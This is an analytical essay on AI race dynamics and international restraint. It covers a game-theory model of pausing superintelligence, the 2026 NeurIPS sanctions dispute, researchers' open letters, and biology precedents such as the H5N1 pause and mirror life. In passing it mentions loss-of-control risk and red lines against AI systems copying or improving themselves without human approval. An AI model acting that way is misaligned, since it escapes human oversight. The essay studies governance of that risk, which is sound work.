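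Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (May 2026) that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. They are answering critics who say that any state would gain by defecting. One of these critics, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in October 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

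In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely, and between 0 and 1 if its rival does, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer harm, *C*, measured relative to the value of a safe win. The chance of losing control is 15% for a winner that raced and zero for one that paused. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, a state level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, and about 82% if it races alone.

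The table gives one state's average score, calculated from their formula for two equal states when the winner keeps everything.

| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races alone | 0.572 | 0.327 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| It pauses alone | 0.060 | −0.185 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing whatever the other does. When *C* passes about 1.6, they are in an assurance game, and each does better by pausing if the other pauses too. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 3), each should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 48% likely to pause. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Making the winner's advantage 30% smaller lowers the first threshold from about 1.6 to about 0.8,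 and so does doubling the technological uncertainty.

The result can be worse when the states are unequal. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both paused. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, it prefers to pause whether or not the trailing state races, while the trailing state prefers to race because that is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If it described the United States and China, restraint by the leader alone would not get the other to pause.

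The model's most serious problem is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins, each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced, and there is no risk of catastrophe. This resembles slow, perfectly safe development more than a moratorium. A real ban would deny both states the benefits while it lasted, and nobody could guarantee zero risk afterwards.

The 15% risk figure is also hard to justify. It draws on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, but the model needs an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. If the risk is 5%, the formula gives a first threshold of 2.9 instead of 1.6. Even this understates the change, because the model assumes that a less risky race also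 gives less of a speed advantage. If racing kept its full speed advantage at a 5% risk, losing control would have to be 6.8 times as bad as winning was good.

Roussel and colleagues recognise that the cost governments perceive is what matters, and they argue it is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. But they don't mention that the Trump administration revoked Biden's order in 2025. The letters and polls are evidence of what researchers and voters think, but governments often act differently.

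The paper acknowledges other limits. Its model has only two players, who each choose once, and more players would probably make a moratorium harder. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although leaders also have elections to win. It leaves out verification, the ways each side could check that the other has stopped. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

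The model refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing. A government that thought racing carried a 15% risk of human extinction, and thought extinction more than nine times as bad as victory was good, ought to stop on its own. Governments haven't stopped, which suggests that their leaders don't believe the risk is so high or don't weigh it this way. Researchers can influence their leaders' beliefs, but it is far from clear that they can do so by agreeing among themselves.

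### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

AI researchers do have international institutions, the most important of which are their conferences. One of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, with the help of 21,921 technical reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). The Wire China (2026) cites figures from AI World, an online map of AI research, which show that China overtook the United States in papers at the 2025 conference. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed the most, a position Google had held before.

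A foundation in California runs NeurIPS. American sanctions law forbids services to "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), the people and organisations on a particular US Treasury sanctions list. NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. On 23 March 2026 the foundation released that year's conference handbook, which said that NeurIPS could not accept papers from SDNs or anyone affiliated with them. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers a wider set of restrictions, so the rule appeared to exclude many more institutions than the law required. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), the rule effectively banned the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, which had previously sponsored the conference.

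Chinese scientific societies responded within two days, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. On 25 March the China Computer Federation condemned the rule and called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to take the conference off its list of recommended venues. On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected the same day.

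On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, said it would stop taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the funds on other conferences (*Statement*, 2026). Researchers applying for CAST projects could no longer list papers accepted there as representative achievements, but Chinese national societies could still evaluate such papers and recognise their influence.

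Some researchers outside China also protested. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced she would not review for the conference. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, who called the policy as first worded "pointless and self-destructive". Several people suggested moving the foundation out of American jurisdiction.

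NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, soon after CAST's announcement. On NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, the organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They say they linked to a tool covering far more than they had to enforce, and never meant to go beyond their legal obligations. They replaced the link and clarified the text.

The correction was narrower than the apology might suggest. The current rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, still bars SDNs and their affiliates, in almost the same words that Global Times quoted from the original. According to the same page, NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions that the US government classifies as "Non-SDN". Global Times reports 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, so the rule still excludes some Chinese entities. Accounts differ on which companies are still excluded. An AI-generated digest in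 Caixin Global (2026) puts Huawei and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, on the SDN list, but The Wire China describes the ban on them as overturned.

CAST continued its boycott after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair (a senior reviewer) for NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that officials at home would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making their events more competitive.

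A conference like NeurIPS could, in principle, help to restrain research. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook already bars work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Organisers can reject a paper that breaks the code of ethics, withdraw one already published, or inform the authors' employers. They could also bar other kinds of research.

But the foundation is subject to one state's law and depends on another state's researchers. If the American government forbids it to serve an institution, it has to comply, even if the organisers disagree. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so the rules have sometimes been relaxed, but only because American officials chose to relax them. Chinese authors and reviewers, meanwhile, can leave, and if their societies saw a new safety rule as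 another American restriction, they could organise a second boycott as quickly as the first. A rule that applied equally to everyone, and that Chinese researchers had helped to write, would probably be better received.

The boycott also showed how quickly researchers can act together when a body that affects their careers tells them to. CAST controlled travel money and recognition, much as NIH controlled grants, so even scientists who disagreed with the boycott had to think about their next application. CAST used this power to defend Chinese institutions' access to the conference. Neither CAST nor the other Chinese societies had such power over researchers in other countries.

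Disputes of this kind can also make restraint harder by reducing contact between researchers. In the assurance game, A needs to be more than half sure of B, and people who work together have more reason to trust each other. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who studied 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that collaboration between the United States and China in AI research peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, said colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

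### Open letters and joint statements

Researchers have also tried to influence one another, and their governments, with public appeals. The scores in the assurance game show why these may have little effect. A side that carries on gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if the other carries on too. Even a side that secretly meant to carry on would therefore have a reason to promise restraint, because it would want the other to hold back. A signature is better evidence when the signer gives something up by signing, or controls the research in question.

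In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, and Stuart Russell, who works in the United States. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. No general pause followed, and companies went on to train far more capable systems. Most of the best-known signatories did not run the laboratories they wanted to pause, unlike the biologists behind the 1974 letter, who wanted to defer experiments they did themselves.

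Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it was easy to sign because it did not require anyone to stop doing anything. Prominent Chinese AI figures also signed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

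In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind current AI. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories in its newsletter. The appeal had drawn in a broad public, but it could not bind the companies.

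The International Dialogues on AI Safety have done the most to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Bengio and Russell started them in 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that at the first meeting, Bengio asked developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell said those who couldn't should not build it.

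The Beijing meeting of March 2024 came closest to an agreement on what to avoid. Participants from both sides, including Hinton and Yao, signed a statement of "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials were enthusiastic. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, produced a declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

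None of these statements binds a laboratory or a government, but international contacts between scientists seem to have had some effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's AI safety body, to a small group of concerned scientists in the late 2010s, and reports that prominent Chinese figures took part in international forums and statements before it was formed. The dialogues have given scientists on each side reason to think that some on the other share their fears, which should help them trust one another. However, most participants are academics and do not decide what the largest companies train.

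The people who do make those decisions were better represented in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. At the letter's launch, its signatories included 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote about the letter. All four companies have their headquarters in the United States, and the reports name no Chinese company among the signatories' employers.

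The letter's signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The letter said that the world does not yet have such tools, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and reads it as preparation for future coordination, with no change of pace now.

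This is close to what the assurance game would recommend. People who believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma with no possible penalty would have little use for ways to check on their rivals, because they would carry on regardless of what they found. The signatories may really prefer restraint if others join in, but they may also be asking for something that requires no sacrifice from them at present. Without a Chinese counterpart to the letter, American officials cannot tell how many people in China's laboratories would sign one.

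Early responses from people with power were mixed. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. Some Meta employees had signed the letter, but on 10 August the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote his words as an example of the belief that a race is already under way.

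## Have scientists held back worldwide without a common funder?

Life scientists have tried several times since the 1970s to restrain research across borders. Four of these attempts suggest that restraint doesn't always require one body with leverage over most of a field, as NIH had over American biology, though governments were involved in all four. If such a body were always necessary, AI research probably couldn't hold back.

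### The 2012 pause on bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the studies' main conclusions and leave out details that would help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

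On 20 January 2012, both teams and other flu researchers promised a 60-day pause in the letter *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) explains that they would halt research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, including experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Richards, in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*, counts 39 signatories worldwide. One was Hualan Chen, a leading flu researcher in China.

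Nobody could punish a laboratory for ignoring the pause, yet no breach came to light. The group was small, its members had signed by name, and publishing the paused experiments would have exposed whoever ran them. Pressure from the US government probably helped too. The government had already intervened over the two papers, and it funded laboratories at home and abroad, so the researchers had reason to restrain themselves before officials imposed restrictions.

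The scientists who started the pause also ended it, after about a year, six times as long as they had promised. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the work was essential for pandemic preparedness and that researchers with their governments' approval should resume. In January 2013, Fouchier and García-Sastre, now part of a larger group, declared the pause over in a second letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. The group said that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close. They accepted that the research was risky, but thought its benefits outweighed the risks because the virus might evolve naturally to spread among mammals.

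When the voluntary pause ended, laboratories in the Netherlands, Canada and China could start again. Under the grant condition, those in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, still had to wait for a decision from Washington, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

The signatories had never agreed that the experiments were wrong. They paused partly to have time to explain the benefits of their work and the precautions they took. The pause is good evidence that rivals in several countries can delay research together, but weak evidence that they can give it up.

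### The American funding pause of 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger abilities. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped releasing money for some of it. According to HHS, the health department that includes NIH, the pause covered studies that would make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or better able to spread through the air among mammals.

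U.S. officials could withhold federal money, but they could only ask researchers with other funding to stop. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that officials encouraged researchers already doing such experiments to pause voluntarily, regardless of who funded the work. The request left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. A Dutch or Chinese laboratory funded by its own government had no obligation to pause.

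This pause held until the government lifted it in December 2017, after adopting a framework for reviewing such proposals. The government had designed it to last until there was a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. The case therefore shows that a grant condition can hold well inside one country but does little beyond that country's grants.

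In July 2026 American officials tried to extend the condition. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home and abroad. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Universities that take federal life sciences money must also report dangerous experiments funded by others. Institutions with no federal money may find it harder to get any later if they don't adopt similar checks. But according to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take new legislation.

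The policy also somewhat reduces the government's influence abroad. It forbids federal funding of life sciences research in "countries of concern", so the government cannot attach conditions to that research through its grants. NIH officials made nearly the same point in 1976, when they decided against a total ban on funding recombinant DNA research.

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts expect the new restrictions to weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

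### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency, said that doctors should alter human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and without changing the genes of descendants (UN News, 2015). The committee also called for a moratorium on heritable editing, at least until it was proved safe and effective, according to a UNESCO statement reposted by the science policy blog CSSP-JNU (2018).

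UNESCO's committee could not punish anyone. National laws had more force, and many happened to agree. Much of Europe already banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the US Congress had stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the procedure.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited human embryos anyway. He had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, and he used the gene-editing technique CRISPR on newly fertilised embryos that became twin girls, according to MIT Technology Review. A third baby was born later. He forged ethics committee approvals to recruit couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, according to press reports of the verdict cited in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*.

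On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). He pleaded guilty and received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000), China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports. He was also banned for life from reproductive medicine. Times Higher Education's *Researcher behind ‘gene-edited babies’ given prison sentence* (2019) quotes the court as saying the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

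The restraint failed to prevent the birth of three gene-edited children. The safeguards didn't catch He Jiankui's experiment beforehand, and it became public because he wanted the credit. A gene-edited child looks like any other, so someone who preferred secrecy might have escaped notice, and nobody can be sure how well restraint has held since.

Still, the Chinese government punished a Chinese scientist for something that scientists elsewhere also condemned, and it needed no treaty or foreign funder to do so. Its motive is hard to judge because the trial was closed to the public. Officials may have cared about the children, China's reputation, or the researcher's deception. Any of these would have given them a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

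### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely one form of each: their DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all work by fitting molecules of particular shapes, so they might do little against it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, livestock, crops and wild species.

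In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building mirror organisms, according to two of them in Think Global Health. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their longer technical report as saying that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. In 2019 the National Science Foundation had awarded $3 million to a project meant to "design, construct, and safely deploy" them, and recipients of that money joined the warning. One of the 38, the biochemist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells before she came to fear irreversible harm, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

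Support has since spread to funders and international bodies. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal money. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, argues for a global forum to define red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium. But no binding worldwide ban exists, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

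Chinese scientists have taken part from early on. A professor at Tianjin University spoke for the university on the 2024 warning and the duty of scientists to prevent misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page lists at least six members from institutions in mainland China. The group is drafting recommendations for preventing mirror life.

The best-known holdout, Ting Zhu of Westlake University, also works in China. He is the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign the joint warning, according to the SNS newsletter *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026). His publication list on the university's website includes a 2025 comment in *Nature* on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The title refers to the molecules, which a scientist could want to keep making without wanting a living mirror cell. Others think a ban is premature.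 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says that restrictions on research and funding put "the cart before the horse", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.

Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects in the past. But he also cites estimates that making one would take another 10 to 30 years. Scientists seem to have held back for less than two years from something nobody can yet do, which is weak evidence of restraint. It is better evidence that people who had been working towards a mirror organism changed their minds.

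Restraint will be harder to maintain as the technology improves. CGTN's *China-led team unveils Asia's first synthetic cell roadmap* (2026) describes more than 100 laboratories in six Asian countries that plan to build ordinary cells from scratch, which would supply part of the knowledge needed for a mirror cell. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that someone might create a mirror organism because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks, or think it would make a usable weapon.

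Kalra and colleagues want the United States to approach China first, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. If the warnings about mirror life are right, this advice makes sense, because a country that made a mirror bacterium alone would endanger itself along with everyone else, and its rivals would gain nothing by copying it. Holding back would therefore not require the trust that an assurance game does. It would depend mostly on whether governments believe the warnings.

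### What took the place of a single lever

The four cases look quite different when set against the features that made NIH's grant condition work.

| Feature | H5N1 pause | US funding pause | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Leading laboratories in several countries | Work with federal money | Whatever each country's law covers | US federal money, plus volunteers |
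| Feared penalty | None beyond reputation | Loss of funding | Prison, in China | Loss of US federal funding |
| Monitoring | Published papers | Grant review | Ethics committees, which He Jiankui deceived | Grant review in the US, little elsewhere |
| Power to revise | The signatories | The US government | Each government separately | Each funder or government separately |
| Assurance | Fairly strong, for a year | Weak outside the US | Moderate | Strong where people accept the warnings |

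No case has all five. The H5N1 pause was international but carried no penalty, and the funding pause, which did carry one, covered only American-funded research. Heritable editing comes closest to lasting, enforceable restraint, with a number of governments each using their own laws for much the same purpose. A field can apparently do without a single means of control if it has several that work toward the same end. Nobody coordinates these, so other conditions have to align them, and AI has few of those conditions.

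The first condition is a small number of capable laboratories. Thirty-nine people could speak for much of H5N1 transmission research. Frontier AI also meets this condition, because a few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. But the condition isn't essential, since a great many laboratories can use CRISPR.

AI differs most from these cases in the money involved. The largest sum mentioned in connection with mirror cells is that $3 million grant, which is tiny compared with private investment in AI. No flu laboratory in 2012 would have lost a market by waiting a year, and no investors were pressing it to continue.

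Restraint is also easier to maintain when others can see a breach. Academic biologists usually gain from forbidden work only by publishing it, which is why He Jiankui revealed his own work. An AI company can earn money from a model without revealing how it trained the model, or use one internally without telling anyone it exists. Even in biology, seeing a breach may not be enough. Kalra and colleagues warn that the first successful mirror organism might already be impossible to contain by the time others discover it.

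Revulsion has also encouraged restraint. Scientists in many countries were appalled by the gene-edited babies. According to a report quoted in slides presented to the National Academies, "no one argued" at a 2025 conference that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. AI research in general doesn't provoke a similar reaction. Many people fear superintelligence, but plenty of researchers, investors and officials see more capable AI as something to compete for.

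National laws on AI don't agree either, so AI lacks the legal overlap that helped with heritable editing.

AI therefore meets one of these conditions, the small number of leading developers, and mostly lacks the other four. Restraint might be easier with a narrower target, such as automated AI research. This was the concern of the company employees who signed the July 2026 letter, and only a few firms are close to achieving it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and on ways to verify what developers are doing. But automated research is also among the things these firms most want, so the problem of money would remain.

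### Was restraint cheap?

A sceptic can object that biologists held back only because they gave up so little. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says mirror life has no practical benefit. Few parents need heritable editing to have a healthy child. But flu researchers thought their experiments were essential, and they resumed them within about a year. On this view, the cases are evidence that AI researchers will hold back from work they don't much want to do.

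Some of the scientists gave something up. Adamala abandoned a research goal, and mirror organisms might have been useful. Chemists can't yet make some promising mirror-image drugs in large amounts, and according to a UK government note, the hope of producing useful mirror molecules at scale is a key motive for developing mirror organisms. But these losses are tiny compared with what an AI company would lose by stopping work on its next model.

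Restraint required researchers to give up little, partly because people chose where to draw the line. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria mostly want research on mirror molecules to continue, and more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times. The bioethics committee's position left doctors free to edit a patient's genes as long as no descendant would inherit the change. In both cases researchers could keep most of the benefits while avoiding most of the danger. If someone could draw a similar line through AI research, companies and governments might have to give up little enough to accept restraint.

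Drawing such a line is difficult even in biology. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would draw it at the mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins. But a mirror ribosome might also be a good way to make mirror proteins for medicine. The UK government's note suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA instead, so that researchers could make short strands for drugs but not a whole genome.

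AI has no obvious equivalent. The general abilities that make a model useful to customers, such as writing software or carrying out long tasks unsupervised, are often the ones that would make it dangerous. Limiting those abilities would be expensive, and the biologists' record gives little reason to expect researchers to accept such a limit voluntarily for long. A ban on something more specific, such as AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, would cost less, and Chinese and Western scientists endorsed such a ban in Beijing.

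## If one country held back, would its rival carry on?

Americans who oppose restraint usually argue that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would carry on and win. This argument combines five claims.

1. China is trying to reach the same goal as the leading American companies. They usually describe that goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a capable person.
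2. China would continue if the United States stopped.
3. It would catch up before the pause ended.
4. Its lead would last.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

Someone can accept a few of these five claims and doubt the rest. A person who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would be only about 33% confident in all five. That confidence could still be enough for them to oppose a pause if they thought a lasting Chinese lead would be a catastrophe.

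### How the idea of a race took hold

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is a history of how American companies and officials used those fears. Its author based it largely on a paper written with three others, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

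In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same argument to sell AI to the military. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had both pressed for more spending. In this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

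The idea that one country could win outright became influential after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of President Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. They had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and keeping China from reaching AGI first became a central aim of American policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same belief among American policymakers and think tanks, many of whom see the competition as zero-sum. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

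Companies also cited the race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

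People have used the AI race to justify nearly opposite policies. Biden's officials invoked it to restrict chip sales, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". They may simply share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it, but companies have clearly found the race useful for getting things they wanted anyway. That is a reason to check their claims, though not to assume they are false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Transformer also has an interest here, which it discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for research groups that helped shape Biden's policy.

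Others appear to hold the view sincerely. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He worries that a government which already runs a high-tech surveillance state would have the most powerful tools for controlling people. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone. It thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so its commercial interests align with its principles.

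On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He added that he did not want China to accelerate while America slowed down, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service (*【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益*, 2026). He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to KPBS (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Amodei believes in the race but would apparently prefer both sides to hold back, as a player in an assurance game would.

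### What China is trying to build

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Officials want AI in as many industries as possible, to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. The country's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all changed the world without any country winning a race for them.

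Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races". In his view, the United States is focusing on AGI and China on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than their American rivals. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion when leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion. State investment funds could make up some of the difference, though local governments control many of them. Transformer reports that the central government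 has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, who helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, thinks a true AGI would have to interact with the physical world. So does Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing. Their view gives China little reason to copy the American strategy of training ever larger language models.

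Sheehan says many people in Washington suspect that China's focus on applications is a "fake out" for a secret AGI programme. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI, and thinks it has fallen behind because its laboratories lack computing power. If he is right, China's priorities could change as soon as the chips became available. Its published plans can't rule this out, because a government short of chips might write the same plans as one that didn't care about AGI.

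Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This seems to be the best reading of the evidence, though China's position could change. The claim that the Chinese state is in the same race as the American companies is therefore weak, although some Chinese companies would like to join it.

Chinese developers could reach dangerous capabilities while pursuing ordinary commercial aims, because a general-purpose model that helps a factory schedule its machines may also be able to write malicious software. A country considering a pause therefore needs to know whether those developers would keep developing AI if it paused, as well as what they are aiming for.

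### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's appeal. Two days after it appeared, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its response, and the ministry published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. Guo called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" but didn't say whether China would slow down. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance and serve nobody's interest.

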